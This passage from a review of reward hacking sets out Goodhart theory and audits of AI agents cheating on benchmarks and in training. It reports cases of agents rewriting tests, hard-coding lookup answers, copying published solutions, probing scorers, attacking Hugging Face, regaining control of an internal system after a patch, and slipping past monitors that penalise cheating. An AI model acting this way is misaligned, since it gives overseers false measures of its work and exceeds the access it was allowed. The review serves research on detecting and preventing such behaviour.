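They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started better. Its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more in this experiment. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both were GPT-3 models.

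Gao and colleagues said that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. That warning seems more relevant now that the time horizon METR reports for GPT-5.6 Sol depends so heavily on how METR counts cheating.

A further limitation is that the gold standard is another reward model, so the experiment measures how the proxy departs from that model, not from what people want. The experiment also doesn't capture the different error introduced when a person prefers a flattering answer to a correct one.

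### Why did the true score fall?

Independent normal noise can't explain why the true value fell, since the true value would then have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal mechanism. For example, longer answers might be better within the reward model's training data, but not once the language model writes answers far longer than those in the data.

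Heavy-tailed errors are another possible explanation. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models, one with about 1.4 billion parameters and the other with about 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used the larger one to score 16,000 chatbot responses as well. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, including those for the chatbot responses, which are the more realistic test. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but found nothing extreme enough to cause the catastrophic case.

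The search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, and OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than these two. But Kwa and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent of quality. The features that lead a reward model to score an answer too highly may also make the answer worse.

They give an example in which dependence limits what selection can achieve, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. True value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The grader is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, but its errors for the rest have a standard deviation of 2. As the required score rises, the survivors are increasingly mediocre outputs with lucky errors, because a mediocre output that scores 8 is much more common than a truly excellent one. However high the required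 score, the average true value never rises above 1, the top of the mediocre range. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, which seems to be a slip, because the better a mediocre output is, the less luck it needs to pass.)

For example, an expert grader might recognise brilliant and terrible essays at once but guess about those in between. Checking that the grader is right on average wouldn't reveal the problem.

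### Harmless and harmful cases

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the error, the gap between the measure and the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the true value and separates four outcomes.

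| Outcome | What happens as selection on the proxy gets harder |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The true value reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative |
| Benign | The true value still reaches its maximum, but the correlation with the proxy among the survivors falls to zero |
| Weak | The average true value stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum |

In the benign case, a measure stops being a good measure in Strathern's sense even though using it was a good idea. A company with a million applicants might interview only those with the very highest test scores. They may all be excellent, but the small differences between their scores are a poor guide to who is best.

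When the true value and the error are jointly normal, the outcome is benign if the true value varies more than the error. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. As selection gets harder:

average true value ≈ minimum score × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the ratio is one half, as in the earlier calculation. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is minus one quarter, so a minimum score of 40 means an average true value of about −10. But a + c is the covariance between the true value and the proxy, so in this second case the two were negatively correlated from the start. A designer who compared them on a sample would have had no reason to use the proxy. When the variables are normally distributed, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never turns harmful.

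Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form requires a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the true value is smallest. The true value averages 1 and can't go below 0. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x², outputs that score over 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If the error were independent of the true value, that average would stay near 1.

A lighter tail makes the outcome worse in this example. If the chance of a large error falls as 1/x³, the average true value drops to about one in a million, because an equally large error requires an even worse output. The usual rule that lighter tails are safer therefore fails when errors depend on quality in this way. Majka and El-Mhamdi don't show how common such errors are, and call for measurements of the tails in real applications.

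### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Much of the theory describes what can go wrong under unlimited optimisation, but developers stop long before that. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, moderate optimisation improved the answers, which is why developers use reward models. Skalse and colleagues cite tests by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built faulty proxies by hand to study reward hacking. Even though these proxies were deliberately faulty, optimising them caused reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

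*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that Skalse and colleagues' standard is too strict to be useful. It starts from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, an agent that improves on the base policy by less than its developer hoped has not hacked its reward.

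In one simulation, a few self-driving cars try to keep traffic moving. The true goal is to reduce everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the cars optimised for speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, which raised the average, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so the data on normal driving did not show that the proxy and the goal could diverge in this way.

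Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. It depends on three quantities: the correlation r, the improvement P in the proxy, and the distance D between the new behaviour and the base policy's. They measure improvements in standard deviations under the base policy:

improvement in true reward ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

D is the chi-squared divergence. To calculate it, one divides how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the base policy. D is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If everything the agent does is twice as frequent under the new policy as under the base policy, D = 1.

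Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 1 standard deviation. With D = 1, the true reward must have improved by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8, or half a standard deviation. With D = 4, the bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. If the agent spends all its time on something the base policy did once in 100 steps, D is 99, and the proxy would have to improve by about 6 standard deviations to rule out a fall in the true reward. If the base policy never did it, the theorem gives no guarantee.

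The bound gives a reason to add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table compares the true reward with and without such a penalty in four of the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues. Higher numbers are better, and the units differ between columns.

| | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy optimised without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
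| Proxy optimised with the best penalty tried | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward optimised directly | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

The proxies were hackable in all four cases, and the penalty turned each loss into a gain. But the conditions were favourable, because the results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer can find only by checking the true reward. The designer also needs some knowledge of the true reward to estimate r, for example from expert scores on a sample of the base policy's work.

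*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses nearly the same definition and proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected with feedback is no longer hackable. This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' theorem, because a repaired proxy can still rank some pairs of policies wrongly, as long as its highest-scoring policy is at least as good as the base policy.

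Staying close to familiar behaviour can also limit how much an agent improves. In the traffic and insulin simulations, the best penalised agent achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by optimising the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved only about a fifth. The best policy there may have been too different from the base policy for a penalised agent to reach, and a developer who had only the proxy couldn't have told that policy apart from a hack.

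## How often do current agents score well without doing the task?

Published rates of reward hacking among current agents range from under 1% to over 90%. The studies test different agents and count different things. Some count successful solutions that the agent copied, others count every attempt to cheat, and one well-known study shows only that cheating was possible.

### A shortcut, its use and its effect

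*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that the benchmark left a shortcut within the agent's reach, which the paper calls an exposure. The second is that the agent exploited the shortcut to get or improve its score. The third is that the score therefore overstated the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure.

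Suppose a school leaves the answer key to an exam in an unlocked drawer. The key is exposed even if nobody opens the drawer. A candidate who copies from the key has exploited that exposure. If she scores 90 and would have scored 40 on her own, her mark is 50 points too high. If she would have scored 88 on her own, she has still cheated, but her mark is only 2 points too high.

Shao and colleagues call this difference the mislead gap:

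G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. Measuring the gap requires a second score, which can come from removing the shortcut and repeating the task.

A score can also mislead when the agent has exploited nothing. WildClawBench, a benchmark of long tasks, gave an empty submission 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it should have received 0, entirely because of faulty grading.

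A team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how vulnerable benchmarks are to cheating. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent attacked the software that runs and grades eight well-known benchmarks. It scored 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. The researchers blame poor isolation between the agent and the grader.

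This agent's scores show that an agent can get a near-perfect score on these benchmarks without the skills they are meant to test, so a reader needs other evidence that an agent earned its score. But because this agent was built to cheat, its scores don't show that ordinary agents exploit the same weaknesses, or that any published score is too high.

### An audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues built HackDetect to check the saved records of finished runs for such shortcuts. It first picks out steps that might matter, such as opening a file that should have been out of reach. A language model then judges whether each step exposed something the agent shouldn't have had access to, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. Finally, the system checks the model's citations against the records. A run doesn't count as misleading if the agent read a hidden file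 but its submission didn't depend on that file.

They applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The table groups their results.

| | Runs audited | Runs with a problem that affected the score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67%) |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (67%) |
| Five sets of runs preselected as suspicious | 478 | 55 (12%) |
| The other nine sets | 1,377 | 21 (1.5%) |

The overall rate of 18% means very little because more than three quarters of the problems came from one benchmark, and because Frontier Science contributed only runs that had passed. The two agents tested on Frontier Science made 960 attempts, and 494 (51%) passed. Without the 331 flagged passes, the pass rate would be 17%. The agents' pass rate working unaided probably lies between those figures, since they might have solved some of the flagged questions without help.

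In most of the flagged Frontier Science runs, the agent found the scientific paper behind the question and copied its solution. Shao and colleagues flag this even if no rule forbade it. They also flag an AutoLab run in which the agent was asked for an efficient sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order), submitted the best published design and got full marks. An employer would be happy for an engineer to look up the design, so the score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the agent can discover new designs.

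NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating in an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. Its practical test is whether the agent used information that would have been unavailable in the realistic setting the evaluation imitates. For example, an agent asked to fix an old bug would fail this test if it looked up the published fix, because a programmer working on the bug when it was new couldn't have done so.

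HackDetect also makes mistakes. On 53 Frontier Science runs labelled by hand, it caught 29 of the 38 that copied from the source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest ones. That gives a precision of 94% and a recall of 76%, so its count of copied answers may well be too low. The precision is high partly because copying was very common in this sample. If the detector flagged honest runs at the same rate on a benchmark where only 2% of runs cheated, its precision would drop to about 9%. Its rate of false flags seems to be much lower elsewhere, since it flagged none of the 820 runs in five of the sets.

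Shao and colleagues could calculate the mislead gap in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. In one case, a program had to work out cause and effect from data, and its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639 once it used the order in which the simulator happened to list the variables. These cases show how large the inflation can be, but they aren't a random sample. The smallest gap, for Frontier Science, equals the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) minus the average score of the other runs (0.403). Some of that gap may therefore come from other differences between the two groups.

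### Did the agent earn its passes?

Other audits look only at successful runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In June 2026, Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

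The 63% is a share of the successes. If the agent had passed 80% of the tasks, for example, it would have retrieved a fix on about 50% of all tasks and worked one out on about 30%. The figure doesn't measure how much retrieval raised the score, because the agent might have worked out many of the retrieved fixes itself.

Shao and colleagues found problems far less often than Cursor did on SWE-bench Pro, in only 14 of 130 runs (11%), even though they had chosen those runs because they looked suspicious. They also used Claude Opus 4.8 for most of their runs. Cursor's agent may have had easier access to the fixes, and Cursor's figure leaves out failed runs. The two auditors may also have distinguished research from retrieval differently. With results this far apart, neither number establishes the rate for this model on this benchmark.

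Blocking a shortcut and seeing how far scores fall is a more direct test than counting suspicious runs, which can't measure the effect on scores. According to NIST, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop could come from losing legitimate information on the site.

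Sediqin and colleagues set a stricter standard for the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam. They applied four checks to each of 84 passes by five agent set-ups. Only 19 passes met all four (22.6%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 33%).

| What the check requires | Passes that failed it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own grader confirms the pass when rerun | 34 |
| A traceable computation produced the answer | 31 |
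| The agent made no serious false claim about its work | 7 |
| The score stays in the same band over five runs | 20 |

Many of the other 77% of passes failed because a rerun gave a different score, which can happen without cheating, so 77% is not the rate of cheating. Some failed because the researchers couldn't rerun the grader, and leaving those out raises the share that cleared every check to 25.7%.

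The check on traceable computation comes closest to measuring reward hacking. Sediqin and colleagues check whether each value in the agent's answer appears in the output of the commands it ran. If the value appears neither there nor in anything the agent read, the agent presumably made it up or guessed it. A model judge then decides whether the task required a computation. By this standard, 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes on the tasks they could regrade were unearned, compared with 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22. The researchers checked all 49 verdicts against GPT-5.6 Sol by hand, including those on runs that hadn't passed, and agreed with every one.

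To test what the check misses, they also inserted correct answers into runs it had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing had produced the value, but only 2 of 45 in which a program had written it. An agent that writes and runs a short script containing an invented number will therefore usually pass the check. The rates also depend on the kind of work. On Terminal-Bench, where many of the results are code and there are fewer values to copy, the check flagged between 4.5% and 12.1% of tasks, depending on the agent, compared with 10% to 51% on Agents' Last Exam.

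### Counting attempts as well as successes

An audit of successful runs leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed. According to Rogero, Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and documented 2 successful attempts to recover the answer key and 16 failed ones. The failed attempts don't inflate the score, but they are just as informative as the successful ones about how the agent might behave in another setting.

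In tests of hacking skills, the reported rate of cheating also depends on what is counted. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of Cybench, a set of security exercises, which found that agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. The paper's own method also counts failed attempts, probing of the test's infrastructure, and searches that name the exercise, so its rates would be higher even for identical behaviour.

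Some of the highest rates come from METR, which found the cheating while trying to measure something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code, or gained access to an answer used to check their work. METR had already tested the tasks on people and other models to make them robust to cheating. Buntz reports that the model cheated in every run of certain tasks where it could see the scoring function.

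METR's findings from 2026 are similar. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. An early version is likely to have the most loopholes, so this figure is a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, which is why METR published three very different time horizons for it.

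In METR's examples, it is sometimes debatable whether the model should have known that a method was unacceptable. Britain's AI Security Institute reduced this doubt by testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security tasks with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. The rules explicitly prohibited some of the shortcuts, while others only departed from the intended solution. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the institute asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

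*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found lower rates on realistic tasks that an agent could complete honestly. Across 13 models, mostly from 2025, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still have a true rate of up to about 4%.

### CheatBench and the Gray Swan tracker

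Two recent projects each compare how often many models cheat when given the same opportunities. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested nine agents in ten categories of work. In December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which has 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench but 4.1% on the tracker.

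Each CheatBench task combines an expectation of honest work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and an action that counts as cheating. In one task, the agent enters a tournament where players use visual evidence to work out where a photo was taken. The photo's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent can notice this clue without cheating, but trying to read the file counts as cheating even if the attempt fails or the agent never uses the answer.

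The instructions mostly imply, rather than state, that the agent shouldn't open the planted file, for instance by describing the task as a job interview or asking for independent work. Phan and colleagues argue that an interviewer doesn't have to list every dishonest act in advance, and that the agent would learn from an explicit ban that someone is checking. This is reasonable, but the results then depend on whether the agent and the researchers read the situation the same way.

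The disagreement is probably widest in mathematics, where the agent must prove an open conjecture and a background page links to a claimed proof, which counts as cheating to open. Mathematicians read one another's proofs all the time, though not when someone has asked them to work independently. All nine agents had cheating rates of at least 52% in this category. Opus 5.5's rate was 62%, and without mathematics its average would be about 5.5% instead of 11%.

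Gray Swan defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria to get favourable outcomes without completing the intended task. This seems to exclude an agent that looks at the answer and then does the work anyway, which CheatBench would count. The definition also leaves unclear whether the scenarios contain planted answers or forbid their use. If they do forbid it, rates would probably be lower, because Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work could reduce cheating substantially.

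The table shows the models for which both projects have published a figure. The tracker's results are as reported by Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site.

| | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Both put Opus 5.5 far ahead of the other two, which is better evidence than either figure alone. They disagree about which of the other two is worse, and they may also disagree sharply about GPT-6 Astra, which has a rate of 47% on CheatBench. Gray Swan's announcement lists "GPT6-Astra" among the models with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%, though this could refer to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's rate as 0.8%, the lowest on the tracker.

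Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios, so a cheating rate of 4% could mean that a model always cheats in one scenario and never in the rest, or that it cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. Users could avoid or monitor one type of task in the first case, but would have to monitor all of them in the second.

### A cheating rate is a performance measure too

A cheating rate has the same weaknesses as any other performance measure, because someone has to choose what counts as cheating, which tasks to include and how to combine them. CheatBench gives its ten categories equal weight, although they don't all measure the same thing. In most, the figure is the share of runs in which the agent tried to cheat. In software engineering, it is the share of tasks on which the agent cheated in at least one recorded attempt, which, like pass@k, rises with the number of attempts. The sycophancy figure measures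 how far a model's estimates shift towards the user's opinion, rather than how often it cheats.

Agents with similar averages can also behave very differently on particular tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same overall rate, 46% and 47%. But when asked to draw a competition entry, Fable looked for the hidden marking criteria in 90% of runs and Astra in none. In tedious calculations, Astra cheated every time and Fable 43% of the time. The rate for the category closest to a company's own work is therefore more useful to it than the average.

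Small changes in the set-up can change the rate of cheating more than switching models does. Phan and colleagues reworded one sentence in a chess task, asking the agent to show its ability against other players rather than beat the best chess programs, and cheating fell sharply. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test with four scenarios, also found that results were very sensitive to the prompt. In METR's 2025 tests, a model that cheated in 80% of runs cheated in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. That increase may be chance, but the request didn't stop the cheating.

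The harness can matter just as much. Phan and colleagues ran six models both with their developers' harnesses and with a general-purpose one. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest average rate of the six with its developer's harness (41.6%) and the highest with the general-purpose one (96.6%). IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* calls Muse Spark the next most honest model after Opus 5.5, but a company that runs it with a different harness may see very different behaviour.

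An agent can also get a low cheating rate without being honest. An agent that did nothing would never open a planted file, and one too weak to find the clue would score just as well. Evaluators should therefore publish the rate of honest success next to the cheating rate. Training on similar tasks could make the problem worse, since a model might learn to avoid planted files but still cheat in other ways. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

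Phan and colleagues found that cheating rates were no lower in runs where the agent said it suspected a test of its honesty than in other runs. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how cheating affects the score, which avoids some of the argument over what counts as cheating. Agents build prediction models from a dataset with a planted shortcut that works on the public data but not on the hidden test data. A large drop from the public score to the hidden score is evidence that the agent relied on the shortcut. Ordinary overfitting, where a model fits accidental patterns in its data, can also cause a drop, so the researchers still have to judge which gains were reward hacking.

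### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. ImpossibleBench gives agents programming tasks that they can pass only by cheating. According to NIST's summary of the results, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more, though Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception. Cursor also found more cheating among more capable models, with GPT models as the exception. SpecBench, another programming test, found less reward hacking in more capable models.

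CheatBench doesn't show a consistent trend from older to newer models. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models, both because they found fewer of the planted clues and because they acted on fewer of those they found. But the pattern varies by task. GPT-5 cheated more often than GPT-6 Astra in creative writing (95% of runs versus 35%) and less often in protein design (5% versus 70%). Excluding sycophancy, the average cheating rate fell from 49% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to about 11% for the next release, Opus 5.5.

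Part of the conflict may come from the tasks. A more capable agent is better at finding shortcuts but needs them less often, because it can solve more tasks without them. Suppose an agent looks for a shortcut only when it can't solve a task, and uses half the shortcuts it finds. The figures below are invented.

| | Can't solve the task honestly | Finds a shortcut | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
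| Weak agent | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Middling agent | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| Strong agent | 10% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Strong agent on harder tasks | 60% | 90% | 27% |

Cheating rises with capability and then falls, but it rises again when the tasks get harder. This would explain why more capable models cheated more on ImpossibleBench, where no agent can succeed honestly. SpecBench measures the gap between an agent's results on visible and hidden tests, and that gap also shrinks when the agent writes better programs. Thaman's results fit the pattern too, since models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

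Differences in capability only partly explain why some models cheat more than others. Agents sometimes cheat on tasks they could have done, and training also affects their tendency to cheat. Thaman compared two models built on the same base and found cheating rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

There is less dispute that capable models can cheat in more elaborate and damaging ways. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face while working on a hacking challenge in a pre-release test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Rogero describes the apparent aim as cheating on the test. METR concluded after an investigation in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to get the answer keys. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, but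 they had been exchanging messages, so their decisions to attack weren't independent.

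## What makes a measure harder to satisfy without doing the task?

Developers can make a grader harder to fool, tell the agent not to cheat, optimize less strongly for the measure, or build an agent that treats the measure as a clue to what the developers want. Each approach helps in some settings and fails in others. Cheating matters more in training than in testing, because training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

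### Graders the agent can't reach

Evaluators can make cheating harder by limiting an agent's access to solutions and tests. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists several ways to do this, including resetting the test files before scoring, deleting project histories that contain the solution, and adding tests the agent hasn't seen. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. In its security evaluations, agents can still install software and visit approved websites, because they often have legitimate reasons to go online, such as reading documentation. Programmers go online for the same reasons, so a test that restricts internet access may understate what an agent could do at work.

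In one set of tool-use tasks, simple protections cut the rate of exploits by 88%, and agents still completed as many tasks as before. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, the designers try to cheat on each task before accepting it, software blocks forbidden actions during the run, and an agent inspects finished work that ordinary tests can't check. In 1,300 runs, agents submitted 132 clear attempts to bypass the grader, and none earned a reward. The 132 would not include any exploit that fooled both the grader and the auditors.

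Separating the agent from the grader also seems to help in scientific research. In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data behind published scientific models and asked them to improve the results. The agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. For example, some reported results only for the part of the test data where they did well, and others hard-coded the final outputs into the program.

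For the main study, the researchers repaired the code and the data splits and withheld the test data from the agent. A second agent scored the submitted models, and a third checked the record of each run for misconduct and flagged none. Agents still beat the best published result on all 20 benchmarks, so the restrictions did not prevent them from making real progress.

The auditors were language models, which can miss things, but they caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. Other companies' models also audited half the runs, and their findings matched. Because Zhong and colleagues changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from hiding the test data.

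### The gap between visible and hidden tests

Hidden tests can also show how far a visible score overstates an agent's work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification, visible tests of single features, and hidden tests that combine those features. For a database program, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification already requires this, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. The measure is:

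gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed almost all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but weaker models passed fewer of the hidden ones. The largest gaps between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size predicted the gap only loosely.

One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. The lookup version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions kept the lookup version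 because it compared only scores on the visible tests.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Combining features is harder than writing them one at a time, so an agent that tried to do the task properly could also score lower on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless treat the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking.

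Another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and without using SpecBench, had the same problem. Its gap was 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a test suite of valid programs, so no test required the compiler to reject an invalid one.

Showing agents more tests had mixed results. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed, perhaps because the agents couldn't do the harder work even when they knew about it.

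A hidden test also becomes less useful if developers consult it too often. If they keep the version of an agent that scores best on it, they are selecting partly for luck, so they need new tests to find out how good that version is.

### Does checking fall behind as agents improve?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that any fixed grader will eventually fail. Checking a solution has traditionally been easier than finding one. The team thinks this is reversing for coding agents, because they can now easily produce a complex program, but checking that it does what the user meant is still hard. Users often can't say everything they want until they see a program that gets it wrong. Training then pushes the model towards whatever the grader misses.

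The team wants a grader to be cheap, cover what the user wants, and resist exploitation. It thinks no existing grader meets all three criteria, because unit tests cover too little, a stronger model can learn to fool model judges, and hiring experts to score every training run costs too much.

In its main experiment, the team removed the obvious leaks from a set of programming tasks, then trained a Qwen model on them. Tampering with the tests no longer helped, since runs that tried it passed less often than average. But runs that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs.

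The team then added a monitor that read the record of each run and lowered the reward for suspicious steps. Between training rounds, a reviewing agent looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
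| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary pass rate fell by almost 8 points while the share of clean passes rose by 20. A developer who looked only at the ordinary pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

However, the same monitor was used both to train the model and to count the cheating, so any trick it couldn't recognise would count as a clean pass. METR warned in 2025 that penalising the cheating a monitor catches also encourages cheating it can't detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then repairing them, instead of punishing the model.

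Agents may look for another loophole after one is fixed. Rogero describes how OpenAI's agents gained administrative control of an internal system in the months before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI revoked their access, patched the faults and continued training. Days later, the agents found another way to communicate through the same system.

The Qwen team's argument is more convincing for tasks like building a web page, where much of what people want is hard to write down, than for tasks with an exact definition of success. A sound proof checker, for example, doesn't become easier to fool as the prover improves, although someone may have given it the wrong theorem. When the team used judges that only looked at a web page's code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. A judge that clicked through the finished page in a browser avoided this, which is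 another case where scoring the result worked better than scoring how the work looks.

### Asking the agent not to cheat

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. In its 2025 tests, METR found that asking o3 to use the intended methods didn't stop it from cheating, and it also tried blunter requests. METR ran each prompt 20 times. According to a table that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in just as many when asked not to cheat. The rate was 70% when the prompt included "Please do not reward hack", and also with a prompt stating that researchers would use the work to fight Alzheimer's disease. That difference is only two runs, so METR had little reason to think that any of these requests worked.

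Requests had more effect in some tests from 2026. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. Cheating meant editing the tests or writing an expected answer into the program. Some agents got a policy document that prohibited both, and some also got a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority.

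| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The policy document | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped cheating altogether, and agents solved about as many problems as before. The other two were Gemini models, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often than at baseline when it had only the policy or only the tool.

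Nine problems are too few to show how well this would work elsewhere. Gomez also included only models that had cheated in at least 8% of baseline runs. If the drop was measured against those same runs, some of it could be regression to the mean. That wouldn't affect the comparison between the policy, the tool and the brief instruction.

The tool probably helps because it gives an agent with an impossible task something acceptable to do. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack listed hard tasks "without a safe exit" among the contributing problems. Repairing the tests may help even more, since models hardly ever cheated on nine similar problems whose tests were sound.

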